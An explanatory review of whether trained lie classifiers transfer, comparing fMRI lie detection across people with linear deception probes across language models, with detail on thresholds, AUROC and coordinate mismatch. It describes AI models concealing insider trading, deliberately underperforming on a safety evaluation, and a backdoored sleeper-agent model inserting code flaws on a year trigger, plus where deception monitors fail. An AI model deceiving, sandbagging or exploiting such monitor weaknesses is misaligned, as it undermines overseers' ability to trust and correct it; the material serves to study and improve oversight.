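# Transferring trained lie classifiers between people and between language models

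## What a trained lie classifier is and what it means to transfer one

A lie classifier is a statistical rule that takes measurements recorded while a person or language model gives an answer and turns them into a score. The higher the score, the more likely the answer is a lie. Researchers train a classifier by collecting answers they know to be lies and answers they know to be honest, then adjusting the rule until the two groups score differently. Neuroscientists have done this with brain scans since the mid-2000s, and AI researchers now do it with the numbers that a language model computes internally as it reads and writes text. Transferring a classifier means using it on a person or model that supplied none of the training examples, or on the original model after it has changed.

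### From a brain scan to a score

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures brain activity indirectly. Active nerve cells change the oxygen level of nearby blood, and the scanner picks up that change in each of many thousands of small boxes of tissue, or voxels, a few millimetres across. A scan of a person answering a question therefore gives a long list of numbers, one per voxel. The older way to analyse such data tests the voxels one at a time. Mahmoudi, Takerkart and colleagues (2012), in *Multivoxel Pattern Analysis for fMRI Data*, review the alternative, which treats the whole list as a single pattern and trains a classifier to tell the patterns of two conditions apart. In its simplest form the classifier is

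f(x) = w·x + b

where x is the list of voxel values, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. To compute w·x, multiply each voxel's value by its weight and add up the results. A total above zero counts as "lie", a total below zero as "truth". Training means finding weights that put the known lies on one side and the known truths on the other. The support vector machine, a popular method in this field, picks the weights that leave the widest gap between them.

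*Classifying spatial patterns of brain activity with machine learning methods*, an early application to lying, explains why such a rule is useful, because a lie detector has to work on an individual, whereas imaging studies had until then compared group averages. In *Feature selection for fMRI-based deception detection*, Jin, Strasburger and colleagues (2009) scanned people who had each taken either a ring or a watch and were instructed to lie about which. The researchers condensed each person's scans into one map for the lies and one for the truthful answers, so 61 people yielded 122 labelled maps of 65,166 voxels each. With some five hundred times more weights than examples, many settings of w will separate the training maps perfectly by luck and then fail on new ones, which is called overfitting. A standard support vector machine scored 55.2% in their leave-one-out evaluation, compared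 with 50% for guessing. Accuracy improved when they used only 124 voxels, but they had selected those voxels using every map they later tested on, which tends to inflate accuracy.

### From activations to a score

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Its counterpart to the voxel map is an activation, the list of numbers that the model computes for a piece of text at a given layer. Activations are easier to get than voxel maps because anyone who runs the model can read them exactly. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each layer adds its output to a running sum called the residual stream, and researchers usually take their activations from this sum. A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property, such as deception, from activations. Most probes are linear, so they use the formula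 above, score = w·x + b, with x now an activation.

Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai, Heimersheim and Hobbhahn published an early recipe for a deception probe in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), and much later work copies it or argues with it. They built the probe for Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta whose activations each hold 8,192 numbers. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, who rebuilt it for a smaller Google model, Gemma 2 9B, set out the steps:

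1. Take a simple statement of fact, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth."
2. Put one of two instructions in front of it: "Pretend you are an honest person making statements about the world", or the same sentence with "a deceptive person".
3. Insert the statement as the model's reply, instead of letting the model write one. The reply is then word for word the same under both instructions.
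4. Record the residual stream at one layer for every token of the reply except the last five. The cut falls before the sentence commits itself to "largest" or "smallest", so the probe cannot simply learn whether the fact is true.
5. Fit a logistic regression, a linear classifier that turns w·x + b into a probability, to predict which of the two instructions came first.
6. To judge a new answer, score each of its tokens and take the mean.

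The reply is the same in both halves of a pair, so the probe can only tell them apart by how the instruction changed the activations. The model did not write these replies, so it told no lies of its own during training. The probe learned to distinguish one instruction from another, and using it to detect lies is an extrapolation. It still did well in the original tests, which included a scenario where the model conceals insider trading and one where it deliberately underperforms on a safety evaluation.

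Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the instructions, the facts, the layer and the choice of tokens. The wording of the instruction pair accounted for 70.6% of the variance in performance, and the choice of facts for 2.5%. On Llama-3.3-70B, the instructions accounted for 71.0%. They conclude that such probes detect an intent to deceive, whatever the subject matter. The figures fit that conclusion, but they would look much the same if the probes detected the role that the instruction assigns.

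### Deception and mere falsehood

Because those instructions use the word "pretend", we need to define what a deception detector should detect. Deception means saying what one believes is false in order to mislead, which is different from being wrong. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) separates the two by comparing a model's statement, its belief and the truth. A model lies when its statement differs from its belief and it intends the listener to accept the statement. It is inaccurate when its belief is false. The benchmark estimates the belief by asking the same question several times in neutral terms, and gets the statement by asking under pressure to lie. Across 27 models, those trained with more compute tended to be more accurate (rank correlation 0.87) and less honest (−0.60). Because accuracy and honesty can move in opposite directions, a classifier that tracks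 whether answers are correct does not measure deception.

Definitions of lying differ on borderline cases. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute, drop the requirement of intent and count any false statement that a model makes while believing it to be false. On that definition, a model that developers have fine-tuned to call the sky green lies only if it still represents the sky as blue. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, focus on a narrower category, strategic deception, meaning a systematic attempt to cause a false belief to bring about some outcome. They doubt that a model playing a deceptive character on request qualifies, since it may only be following instructions inside a fiction. They also point out that a prompt can change what a model takes to be true, in which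 case its false answer is sincere. The Goldowsky-Dill training pairs rely on this kind of requested role-play, so it remains unclear whether the probe detects strategic deception, even in the model that supplied its training data.

### Scores, thresholds and false alarms

A probe gives each answer a score and flags it as a lie if the score is above a chosen threshold. The false-positive rate is the share of honest answers that score above the threshold. Raising the threshold lowers this rate but leaves more lies undetected.

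AUROC measures how well a detector separates lies from honest answers, without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen lie scores higher than a randomly chosen honest answer, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1.0 is perfect. A value under 0.5 means honest answers tend to score higher than lies, as happened when the rebuilt probe of Natarajan and colleagues had an AUROC of 0.374 on one part of MASK.

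A probe with a high AUROC can still miss many lies. *AgentDecept* (2026) tests probes on falsification by AI agents that use software tools. The probe reads the activations of GLM-4.7-Flash as it replays transcripts produced by Google's Gemini, so the activations come from a model reading the lie rather than the model that told it. The probe's AUROC was 0.979, but it caught 56.8% of the falsified transcripts when the threshold was set for a 2% false-positive rate on neutral turns, and 18.9% at a 1% rate. The threshold can also be set incorrectly. When Cooney and colleagues re-implemented the Goldowsky-Dill probe, they found that the released code set the threshold from pooled scores of individual tokens, although the method scores each whole answer by the average of its token scores. Correcting this cut the share of lies caught on a role-playing test from 96% to 73.2%.

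A threshold that worked on one model can fail on another, even if the classifier ranks answers just as well. Suppose every score is higher on the new model by the same amount. Lies still rank above the same honest answers, so AUROC doesn't change, but the old threshold now flags far too many honest answers. A similar problem can arise when a probe is applied to a new kind of lie. Cooney and colleagues tested the Goldowsky-Dill method on models they had fine-tuned to conceal things, such as a belief about the user's gender. Its median AUROC was 0.75, but its median balanced accuracy was only 0.52. (Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared; guessing gives 0.5.) The scores still separated lies from honest answers to some extent, but most of that separation was lost when a threshold calibrated on ordinary requests was applied.

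### What can change between training and use

A frozen probe is one that researchers apply to a new or changed model without any retraining. A frozen probe, or a brain-scan classifier, may face any of these changes:

- Another person. Brains differ, but they share an anatomy. Jin and colleagues could apply one standard map of grey matter to all 61 participants, so that a given voxel sat in roughly the same place in each head.
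- An unrelated model. Here there is no shared anatomy. Each model's activations come in native coordinates, whose axes have no fixed meaning in another model. The lists often differ in length too, and then w·x is not even defined.
- A later version or a fine-tune of the same model. The list keeps its length if the architecture stays the same, and the axes start out the same, but further training has altered the computation that fills them.
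- Another persona, meaning a character or role that the model speaks as because of its instructions or its training. When an instruction sets the persona, the network itself is unchanged.
- Another kind of lie, for instance a hidden motive where the training examples were false facts. This can happen within a single mind, and it often accompanies one of the other changes.

The problem of coordinates arises only for detectors that use a model's internal activations, which have no common format across models. *How to Catch an AI Liar* (2023) describes a detector that uses only the model's answers. After a suspected lie, it asks the model a fixed set of unrelated yes-or-no questions and classifies the pattern of replies. Each input to the classifier is a reply to the same question in every model, so a classifier trained on GPT-3.5 could be used without retraining on LLaMA-1 and on models fine-tuned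 to lie.

Transferring a fitted probe is different from transferring the recipe for training one. Cooney and colleagues trained a new Goldowsky-Dill probe for each model in a large set of open-weight models. On prompted lies, the median balanced accuracy was 0.84, with a range from 0.64 to 0.95. This is good evidence that the recipe works across models, but the study did not test whether a probe fitted to one model works on another.

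### Held-out examples and held-out minds

Researchers normally test a classifier on examples they kept out of training. If those examples come from the same person or language model as the training data, a good result shows that the classifier has done more than memorize its training examples, but not that another person or model would produce the same pattern. Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017), in *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning*, state the general rule that test data should relate to the training data in the same way that data in actual use will.

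A test that breaks this rule can be badly misleading. In medical diagnosis, if several recordings from each patient fall on both sides of the split, a flexible classifier can learn to identify the patient and assign the diagnosis it saw in training, as M. A. Little explains in *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies*. Lie experiments usually prevent this because each participant supplies both lies and truths, so identity alone doesn't predict which is which. But the classifier may still learn how a particular person's lies differ from their truths, for example through extra effort or a habit of hesitating, and the held-out examples from that person will share the habit.

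The remedy for brain scans is the leave-one-person-out test, which trains a classifier on all participants but one, tests it on that one, and repeats this for each participant. Little accepts that the problem is important but argues that splitting by person does not fix all of it. There is some reason to expect classifiers to do worse on a new person. *Regulation of craving for real-time fMRI neurofeedback based on individual classification*, which studied craving rather than lying, found that classifiers fitted to one person did better than classifiers fitted across people in every comparison. The next section covers the evidence on how lie classifiers perform on unseen people.

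A probe trained to detect a language model's lies can perform much worse on new kinds of lie, even when the model stays the same. Natarajan and colleagues trained probes on 80% of each of ten deception datasets and tested them on the remaining 20%. AUROC was at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. The standard Goldowsky-Dill probe, which was not trained on any of these datasets, averaged 0.689 on the same ten with the same model. Testing a classifier on a new model or person takes it even further from the conditions it was trained on.

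Researchers disagree about how much of that distance a detector can cover. Some think each model needs its own detector, because a probe's weights have meaning only in the coordinates of the model that supplied its training data. Others think models trained on similar text share enough internal structure for one detector to serve many of them, perhaps after some translation between coordinates. More sceptical researchers think a detector that transfers has often learned something other than deception, such as a topic, a role or a style of wording, that happens to accompany lies in both settings.

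## How brain-scan lie classifiers perform on new people

Few researchers have measured how much accuracy fMRI lie classifiers lose on people who supplied none of the training scans. Writers on fMRI lie detection often assume that there is a loss, which is reasonable because brains differ. *Integrating Brain Science and Law* (2017), for example, lists the variable reliability of comparisons between individuals and groups among the limits of fMRI. A fall from 99% to 88% accuracy in one study had a different cause, although it seems to show this loss.

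### Where the 99% and the 88% come from

In *Classifying spatial patterns of brain activity with machine learning methods* (2005), Christos Davatzikos and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania analysed scans of 22 male undergraduates who were concealing a playing card. Each man received an envelope containing the five of clubs, the seven of spades and $20. One investigator told him to choose one card to deny having and to admit having the other. He could keep the money only if he hid which card he was lying about. A second investigator, at the scanner, asked him to answer everything truthfully, which gave him someone to deceive. He then saw one card at a time and pressed a button for "yes" or "no". He saw each of his two cards 24 times, and cards he did not have 192 times in total.

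To turn each response into a list of numbers, Davatzikos and colleagues divided the brain into 560 cubes with 16 mm sides and averaged the response within each cube. The 22 men supplied 48 such images each, 1,056 in all. The classifier was a support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel, which can draw a curved boundary between lies and truths where the formula w·x + b can only draw a flat one. It scores a new image x by comparing it with stored training images x_i:

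f(x) = Σ α_i y_i exp(−‖x − x_i‖² / 2s²) + b

Here y_i is +1 if the stored image came from a lie and −1 if it came from a truthful answer, α_i is a weight set in training, and s controls how quickly similarity falls with distance. The exponential term is close to 1 when a stored image closely resembles x and close to 0 when it does not, so a new image tends to get the label of the training images most like it. Such a classifier could do badly on new people, because the images most like a person's new image are often that person's own, and the training set contains none of them.

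The 99% figure (99.3% before rounding) is the share of images that the classifier labeled correctly after training on those same images. To measure prediction, Davatzikos and colleagues set aside a random 1% of the images, about ten, then trained on the rest and tested on the ones set aside. They repeated this 30 times and got 87.9% accuracy. All the men's images were in a single pool, so nearly all of a tested man's other images were still in the training data.

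The leave-one-person-out test was a separate analysis. For each man, the researchers averaged the 24 lie images into one and the 24 truth images into another. Each round used 42 of these averaged images for training and two for testing. Accuracy was 88.6%, or 39 of 44 images. The paper's abstract gives 99% in one sentence and 88%, for participants not included in training, in the next. The fall comes from overfitting, because accuracy had already dropped to 87.9% when the same men were in both the training and test data. A reader of the abstract could easily attribute it to the change from familiar to unfamiliar brains.

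The classifier was 87.9% accurate on men it had trained on and 88.6% accurate on new men. This is the study's closest comparison of the two, and it shows no loss. However, the test on new men also used averages of 24 images. Averaging removes a lot of noise, which should make the task easier, but it also cut the training set from over a thousand images to 42, which should make it harder. Davatzikos and colleagues mention this trade-off. The sample is also small. Even if we treat the two images from each man as independent, the 95% confidence interval for 39 correct out of 44 runs from about 76% to 95%, so a real loss of ten points could easily have gone unnoticed.

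Much of the accuracy also depended on the curved boundary. Fisher's linear discriminant, which draws a flat boundary, scored 65.6% on the single images, and a classifier that used only the most informative cube scored 63.1%. The researchers did not report the linear method's accuracy on men left out of training.

### Rescaling each person's scans

Before training anything, Davatzikos and colleagues put each man's scans on a scale of his own. They pooled all of his lie and truth images, found the smallest value m_i and the largest value M_i, and replaced every value x with

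x′ = (x − m_i) / (M_i − m_i)

so that everyone's values ran from 0 to 1. They did the same for the man they were about to test.

A simple model shows why this can matter so much. Suppose a classifier gives person i's truthful answers a score of a_i and their lies a score of a_i + d_i. A single threshold t sorts both correctly only if a_i < t < a_i + d_i. Now let lying add the same amount d to everyone's score, and let the baselines a_i be normally distributed across people with standard deviation 2d. Every person's lies then score higher than their truths, yet the best single threshold labels only 60% of answers correctly. Putting each person on a common scale removes much of the variation in a_i, but it doesn't help with people for whom d_i is small or negative.

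The rescaling does not use labels showing which of the new man's answers were lies, but it does require scans of him doing the whole task, including both lies and truths. If an examinee told only the truth, m_i and M_i would come from truthful answers alone, and rescaling would stretch those answers across the range that lies and truths together covered for everyone else. An examiner could try to avoid this by first having the examinee tell known lies about harmless subjects, but would then have to assume that those lies resemble the one under investigation.

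The researchers got the 88.6% figure on new people after calibrating the measurements to each person. Other ways of normalizing, such as standardizing each cube across people or adjusting by baseline scans, all gave worse results. Because the researchers compared the options on the same 22 men, the one they kept may look slightly better than it would on a fresh group. They concluded that one can train classifiers for a specific experimental set-up, but that their results do not show that a "universal classifier" is possible.

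### Other tests on people outside the training set

Langleben, Loughead and colleagues (2005), in *Telling the truth from lie in individual subjects with fast event-related fMRI*, ran the card experiment that supplied those scans, so the two papers are not independent. Their own classifier was much simpler, a logistic regression on the average signal in 14 brain regions, with a few terms for combinations of regions. It correctly labelled 78.0% of single responses from the 22 men used to fit it. On four more men doing the same task, the fitted model labelled 153 of 200 responses correctly, or 76.5%. It correctly labelled 68.8% of the lies and 83.7% of the truthful answers.

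The 1.5-point loss again compares training fit with prediction. It is far smaller than the fall from 99% because the model's 18 terms are too few to memorize much of a thousand responses. But the test included only four people, each supplying about a quarter of the responses, so guessing on just one of them would have lowered the overall accuracy by six or seven points.

The design of the card task makes both Pennsylvania results harder to interpret. Participants pressed "no" for every card they did not have and for the card they lied about. They pressed "yes" only for the truth card, which accounted for 24 of 240 presses. This rare response was also slower, averaging 806 milliseconds against 717 for lying. The single region that best separated the two conditions, in the left parietal lobe, was more active for truth. Langleben and colleagues concluded that the direction of the difference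 depended on how much each card stood out, and so on the task. A rare button press probably produces similar activity in most brains, and a classifier that had learned to recognize it would transfer very well to other students doing the same task. In a task where the lie is the rare response, the classifier might label lies as truth and truth as lies.

Kozel, Johnson and colleagues (2005), in *Detecting Deception Using Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging*, tested many more unseen people, using the ring-or-watch task from the previous section. Participants denied taking either object, so each lied about one and told the truth about the other. The researchers developed their analysis on 30 people, then applied it to 31 others. It identified the stolen object for 93% of the first group and 90% of the second. This is the best evidence from the early studies that a method can carry over to new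 people, because the test group was separate and reasonably large.

The method's task was also easier because everyone in the study had taken one of two objects. It only had to identify which of a person's two sets of answers looked more like lying. In the model above, the baseline a_i cancels out of this comparison, so the comparison succeeds whenever d_i is positive.

Kozel's group later tested its method on people who were not all lying. They first ran a mock crime on 36 people and classified 25 of them correctly (69%). They then gave those 25 a second task, in which only some committed a mock crime but all denied it. The method flagged everyone who had committed the crime, but it also flagged 67% of those who had not. It had already worked once on these people, so a general failure to read their brains is unlikely to explain the false positives. The method compares a person's own answers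 with each other, and for those who had not committed the crime, neither set of answers contained a lie.

Cephos, a company that sold tests based on Kozel's work, scanned the defendant in *United States v. Semrau*, a Medicare fraud trial, in three sessions. One session indicated deception, but the company discounted it because, it said, he was tired. In 2010 the magistrate judge recommended excluding the evidence, partly because nobody knew the test's error rate in real life. If fatigue can reverse a result, a fixed classifier must work despite changes within one person as well as differences between people.

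Jin and colleagues used scans from the same 61 people for a harder task, classifying a single map as a lie or a truth. A standard support vector machine scored 55.2% on this task, as noted in the previous section. They also tried the large-cube approach of Davatzikos and colleagues on these scans, and it scored below 60%. They suggest that differences in the participants or in the classifier's settings might explain the gap from 88%. Another possible explanation is the 0-to-1 rescaling, which they do not list among their steps.

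Baselines cannot be the whole explanation, because the maps in the main analysis already measured each person's lies and truths against that person's neutral answers, which should have removed much of the variation in a_i. The tested person may also have been in the training data, since Jin and colleagues call their test "leave-one-out" without saying whether they left out a map or a person. If they left out a single map, the same person's other map stayed in training with the opposite label. Two maps of one brain tend to look alike, so the other map could have pulled the prediction towards the wrong answer. Either way, the study failed to reproduce high accuracy on new data, but it did not isolate the effect of changing the person.

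Cacioppo makes the most direct argument against a shared pattern in *A New Approach to Detecting Deception Using Learning Theory*, the final report of a US Army project that ended in 2006. George Monteleone, who worked on the project, published on the same question with colleagues in 2009. The team used card-task scans from 14 men and women aged 23 to 48. For each participant, they mapped the regions where the other 13, as a group, showed more activity for lies than for truths. They then checked whether that participant showed significant activity in the same places, looking at nine regions.

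Eight of the 14 people showed the expected activity in at least five of the nine regions, and four showed it in one or none. Only two regions, both towards the middle of the frontal lobes, showed the expected activity more often than in a simulation of chance. Cacioppo concluded that fMRI does not seem to offer "invariant markers of lying that generalize across individuals".

The analysis does not support so strong a conclusion. The team tested whether each region reached statistical significance within a single person, over two short scanning runs. Noise can keep a weak but ordinary response from reaching significance. A classifier does not need any one region to be significant, because it combines weak evidence from many regions. Cacioppo partly answers this objection by noting that a more lenient threshold barely improved the results, which he takes as a sign that the people were processing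 their lies differently. The team did not check whether the four people without the pattern had a reliable pattern of their own. If they had none, a classifier trained on their own scans would have failed too.

| Study | What the classifier decided | Was the tested person in the training data? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davatzikos and colleagues, single images | Lie or truth, for one response | Yes | 87.9% |
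| Davatzikos and colleagues, averaged images | Lie or truth, for a person's average | No | 88.6% |
| Langleben and colleagues, 22 men | Lie or truth, for one response | Yes (training fit) | 78.0% |
| Langleben and colleagues, 4 more men | Lie or truth, for one response | No | 76.5% |
| Kozel and colleagues, first 30 people | Which of two objects the person took | Yes (used to develop the method) | 93% |
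| Kozel and colleagues, next 31 people | Which of two objects the person took | No | 90% |
| Jin and colleagues, 61 people | Lie or truth, for one map | Unclear | 55.2% |
| Cacioppo, 14 people | Whether the person shows the group's pattern | No | 57% in at least five of nine regions |

### Training on one's own brain and on other people's

To measure how much accuracy a classifier loses on new people, researchers would have to train one version on a person's own scans and another on everyone else's, then test both on the same answers. None of the lie studies in the table made this comparison, but *Detecting individual memories through the neural decoding of memory states* (Rissman, Greely and Wagner, 2010) made it for memory.

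Sixteen people studied 210 faces and about an hour later looked at 400 faces in the scanner, half of them new. For each face, they reported either that they recollected it or that they thought it was old or new, with high or low confidence. A classifier trained on a person's own scans separated old faces the person had recognized from new faces correctly called new with an average AUROC of 0.83. It also separated faces people thought were old from faces they thought were new when all the faces in the test were old (0.75) or all were new (0.70). It detected people's impression of remembering a face. When people called a face new with low confidence, the classifier could not distinguish faces they had seen from faces they had not (0.51).

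Rissman and colleagues then repeated these analyses with the tested person left out of training. Performance was similar, and none of the eight comparisons showed a statistically significant difference after correction for the number of tests. This is the best evidence here that a brain-scan classifier can work nearly as well on a new person as on someone whose scans it was trained on, though the study concerned memory and participants had no reason to hide anything. With 16 people and a corrected threshold of p < 0.0063, the tests could have missed a modest loss in performance. When people said with low confidence that they had seen a face before, a classifier trained on their own scans could tell real memories from false ones slightly better than chance (0.59), but one trained on other people's scans could not do so reliably.

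Changing the task hurt performance much more than changing the person. In a second experiment, seven people first judged only whether faces were male or female, and later judged whether they remembered them. A classifier trained on the memory task had an AUROC of 0.50 (chance) on the male/female task, even though the faces were again a mix of old and new. It is reasonable to suspect that changing the task would also hurt lie classifiers. Nearly every success in the table comes from new people who did the same task under the same conditions as the people in the training set.

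Results on other mental states are mixed. In the craving study from the previous section, personal classifiers did better in every comparison. But *Brain neuromarkers predict self- and other-related mentalizing* (2026) describes four classifiers for thinking about oneself and other people, with data from 232 participants in five studies. Each test used a research site left out of training, so both the scanner and the people were new, and average accuracy ranged from 83% to 96%. These were two-choice tests, which are easier than labelling a single scan, as explained above. Even so, the sample included adolescents and clinical patients, a much broader group than in any of the lie studies.

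The usual claim that fMRI lie classifiers become less accurate on new people has therefore been neither proven nor disproven. Classifiers and decision rules have worked on unseen people at rates between about 77% and 90%, in small samples, with the task held fixed and often with some form of comparison within the person. These figures don't show how much accuracy was lost, because there was no personal classifier to compare against. Possibly very little was lost, at least among healthy young adults lying on instruction. A later section covers a more recent leave-one-person-out result from Lee and colleagues (2024), which is more informative about what such a classifier detects.

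### People who lie in different ways

The same signal can appear in different places in two brains, which is partly a technical problem. Researchers already warp each scan to a standard anatomy, and hyperalignment, explained in a later section, goes further by matching brains on how they respond. The problem is harder when the same signal, in the same place, accompanies lying in one person and honesty in another.

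Most theories of the lying brain start from the idea that lying takes effort, because a liar has to hold back the truth and keep two versions of events in mind. This effort should increase activity in prefrontal regions involved in cognitive control. Those regions do tend to be more active during lies, but no single region is more active in every published study. *Current Research and Potential Applications of the Concealed Information Test*, a 2012 review, notes that even studies with similar procedures failed to replicate one another fully. Some of that inconsistency is surely noise from small samples, and some may come from differences between the people scanned.

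Joshua Greene and Joseph Paxton (2009) let participants decide whether to lie. People predicted coin flips for money, and in some rounds they reported afterwards whether they had been right, so they could cheat. The experimenters could not tell which wins were false, but they could identify people whose reported accuracy was too high to be luck. According to Diagnostic Imaging's *fMRI proves honest people don't even think about lying*, control regions of the brain were active in cheaters both when they lied and when they passed up a chance to lie. Honest participants did not show this activity when they told the truth. Greene said of the cheaters that "it's not clear what those control processes are doing". The processes might have been suppressing the urge to lie, suppressing the urge to tell the truth, or doing something unrelated to either. For lie detection, Time wrote, this implies that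 prefrontal activity may be a sign of truth-telling in some people.

Greene and Paxton's cheaters have a high baseline a_i. If a detector measures control-related brain activity and its threshold was set on honest people, it would tend to flag cheaters' truthful answers as well as their lies. Rescaling each person's scans might correct this.

Speer, Smidts and Boksem (2020) gave people chances to cheat for money. People who cheated often showed more brain activity linked to cognitive control when they were honest, while people who were mostly honest showed more when they cheated. This suggests that control activity overrides a person's default behavior. The difference d_i between lies and truths is then positive for one group and negative for the other, so no choice of scale or threshold will make one rule fit both.

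A leave-one-person-out test can miss this problem. Suppose lying raises control activity by d in a share p of the participants and lowers it by d in the rest. The average difference in the pooled data is pd − (1 − p)d, or (2p − 1)d. If the groups are equal, the signals cancel and a classifier trained on the pooled data learns nothing from control activity. If 90% of the participants are in the first group, the average difference is still 0.8d, so the classifier will learn the majority's pattern. If the signal is strong, it will score about 90% on people left out of training, but it will be wrong almost every time on people in the minority group. An examiner who saw only the 90% score would not know that the errors fall repeatedly on the same people, who in Speer's data would be the habitual cheaters.

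Nobody has shown that the classifiers in the table fail in this way, but their tasks could hardly have revealed it, because the experimenters told everyone when to lie. Someone told to deny having a card does not have to overcome temptation or a habit of honesty, so such tasks may make people look more alike than they would when lying for their own reasons. The Pennsylvania participants were also all right-handed male students of about 19, and Langleben and colleagues warned that results from healthy volunteers might not generalize to abnormal populations. Scans of criminal offenders with antisocial personality disorder give that warning some support, since a large proportion did not show the usual prefrontal response during instructed lying.

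People also differ in how well they have rehearsed their lies. Cacioppo notes that the participants in his data had not rehearsed much, which should have made control activity easier to see. In another early fMRI study, memorized lies produced less activity than improvised ones in nearly every region the study linked to deception. The brain activity of a suspect who has repeated a false story for months may therefore differ from that of a student lying in a card game mainly because of rehearsal, rather than anatomy or character, and matching the two brains more precisely would not remove that difference.

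## The case for a separate detector for each model

Language models have nothing like the shared anatomy that lets researchers line up one person's voxels with another's. If a probe gives a large weight to the 500th number in one model's activation, there is therefore no reason to expect it to work on another model. This mismatch of coordinates is the simplest argument for training a new detector on every model. A more ambitious argument is that two models might arrive at the same lie by different computations, in which case the old probe would fail even with a perfect translation between their coordinates.

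### Why the axes do not match

Many pairs of models differ so much in size and depth that a probe trained on one cannot be used on the other. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) used models whose activations hold from 2,048 numbers (Qwen2.5-3B) to 4,096 (Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B). Llama-3.1-8B also has 32 layers while Google's Gemma-2-9B has 42, so a probe fitted at Gemma's layer 40 has no obvious corresponding layer in Llama. One can choose a layer at the same relative depth, but the most useful depth changes with the task and the model.

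Equal size does not solve the problem, as a thought experiment shows. Take a trained model and rotate its residual stream, replacing every activation x with Qx, where Q is a rotation matrix. Each layer reads from the stream through one set of weights and writes back through another. If we undo the rotation in all the reading weights and apply it in all the writing weights, the model produces exactly the same output for every input. (In models like Llama, we must first merge a per-coordinate scaling step into the reading weights.) The rotated model tells the same lies for the same reasons, yet the old probe now computes w·Qx where it used to compute w·x. The probe that works is Qw, because

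(Qw)·(Qx) = w·x

Training rewards a model for its output, which is the same for every Q. We therefore have no reason to expect two models that start from different random weights to end up with matching axes.

### What a frozen probe keeps when the direction turns

The damage depends on the angle between the direction the probe reads and the direction that separates lies from honest answers in the new model. Tsatsos (2026) works out this relation for an idealized case in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*. He applied it to harmful requests, but it holds for any two classes.

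Suppose the new model's activations form two Gaussian clouds, one for lies and one for honest answers, each with standard deviation σ in every direction. The centres of the clouds are d′ standard deviations apart along a unit vector v. The frozen probe projects each activation onto a unit vector u, which makes an angle θ with v.

1. Along u, the two centres are d′σ(u·v) apart, which equals d′σ cos θ.
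2. The clouds are round, so their spread along u is still σ. The separation has shrunk from d′ to d′ cos θ.
3. Pick a random lie and a random honest answer and subtract their scores. The difference is Gaussian with mean d′σ cos θ and standard deviation σ√2.
4. AUROC is the chance that this difference is positive:

AUROC = Φ(d′ cos θ / √2)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. When the probe points exactly the right way, cos θ is 1 and the formula becomes Φ(d′/√2).

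For a probe that has no relation to the new model, the baseline is the typical cosine between two unrelated directions in 4,096 dimensions, which is about 1/64 in size. This corresponds to an angle of about 89°, and nearly all directions in the space are almost perpendicular to the probe. If we choose axes so that the probe lies along one of them, its cosine with a random unit vector is one of that vector's coordinates. The squares of the 4,096 coordinates add up to 1, so they average 1/4,096, and a typical coordinate is about 1/64 in size.

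The table shows the case where d′ = 3. The last column assumes someone has reset the threshold on the new model to flag 1% of honest answers.

| Angle between probe and lie direction | Cosine | Separation left | AUROC | Lies caught at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 | 3.00 | 0.98 | 75% |
| 30° | 0.87 | 2.60 | 0.97 | 61% |
| 45° | 0.71 | 2.12 | 0.93 | 42% |
| 60° | 0.50 | 1.50 | 0.86 | 20% |
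| Unrelated direction, about 89° | 0.016 | 0.05 | 0.51 | 1% |

The cosine between unrelated directions is as likely to be negative as positive, so an unrelated probe is as likely to have an AUROC of 0.49 as 0.51, and is useless either way. A 30° turn hardly affects AUROC, although it lowers the share of lies caught at the strict threshold from 75% to 61%. The coordinate argument is therefore strong for unrelated models but much weaker for a model and its own fine-tune, where Tsatsos measured turns of 17° to 35° for harmful requests.

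Real activations do not vary equally in all directions, and Tsatsos offers the formula only as a reference point. If a few directions contain most of the variation, a probe that overlaps with them by chance can do far better or far worse than the figures in the table.

### Moving a probe between two models of the same size

Bakker and Louizos tested the coordinate argument on the only pair of models in their pool that allowed it. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B come from different companies, but both have 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per activation, so a probe fitted to one will run on the other without adjustment. Bakker and Louizos trained linear probes at layer 25 of each model and applied each one to layer 25 of the other model.

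These probes were trained for tasks other than detecting deception. On multiple-choice trivia, some predicted which option the model was about to choose and others predicted which option was correct. Standard probes for these tasks had an average AUROC of 0.966 on the models that supplied their training data, but 0.480 when moved between Llama and Mistral. A separate set of probes predicted whether a safety classifier, Llama Guard 3, would label the model's reply unsafe, and these averaged 0.497 after the move. Both averages after the move are about what guessing would give.

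Individual trivia AUROCs ranged from 0.196 to 0.695, a much wider range than the round-cloud formula allows for unrelated directions. The lowest came from a probe for the correct answer to two-option science questions, whose scores on Mistral tended to rank the two classes in the wrong order. The highest had a standard error of 0.172 over three repetitions. Someone who tried a single dataset could easily get an AUROC of about 0.7 and conclude that the probe had partly transferred, when another dataset or random seed would have given the opposite impression.

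This is good evidence that matching dimensions are not enough for a probe to transfer, but it comes from one pair of models. It also doesn't show why the probes failed, because they would fail whether the two models held the same information along different axes or held different information altogether. Different axes were clearly a large part of the problem here, because the trivia average for the same pair rose to 0.940 when Bakker and Louizos described each activation by its similarity to shared example texts, a method the next section explains.

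### Probes for sleeper agents

An earlier result, closer to deception, fits the coordinate argument. In *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied models that the company had trained to misbehave on a cue. One such model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when it gave 2024. They used a probe to predict, from the last token of the prompt, whether the model was about to misbehave. The models had a hidden harmful goal, but the probe did not test whether any statement was a lie.

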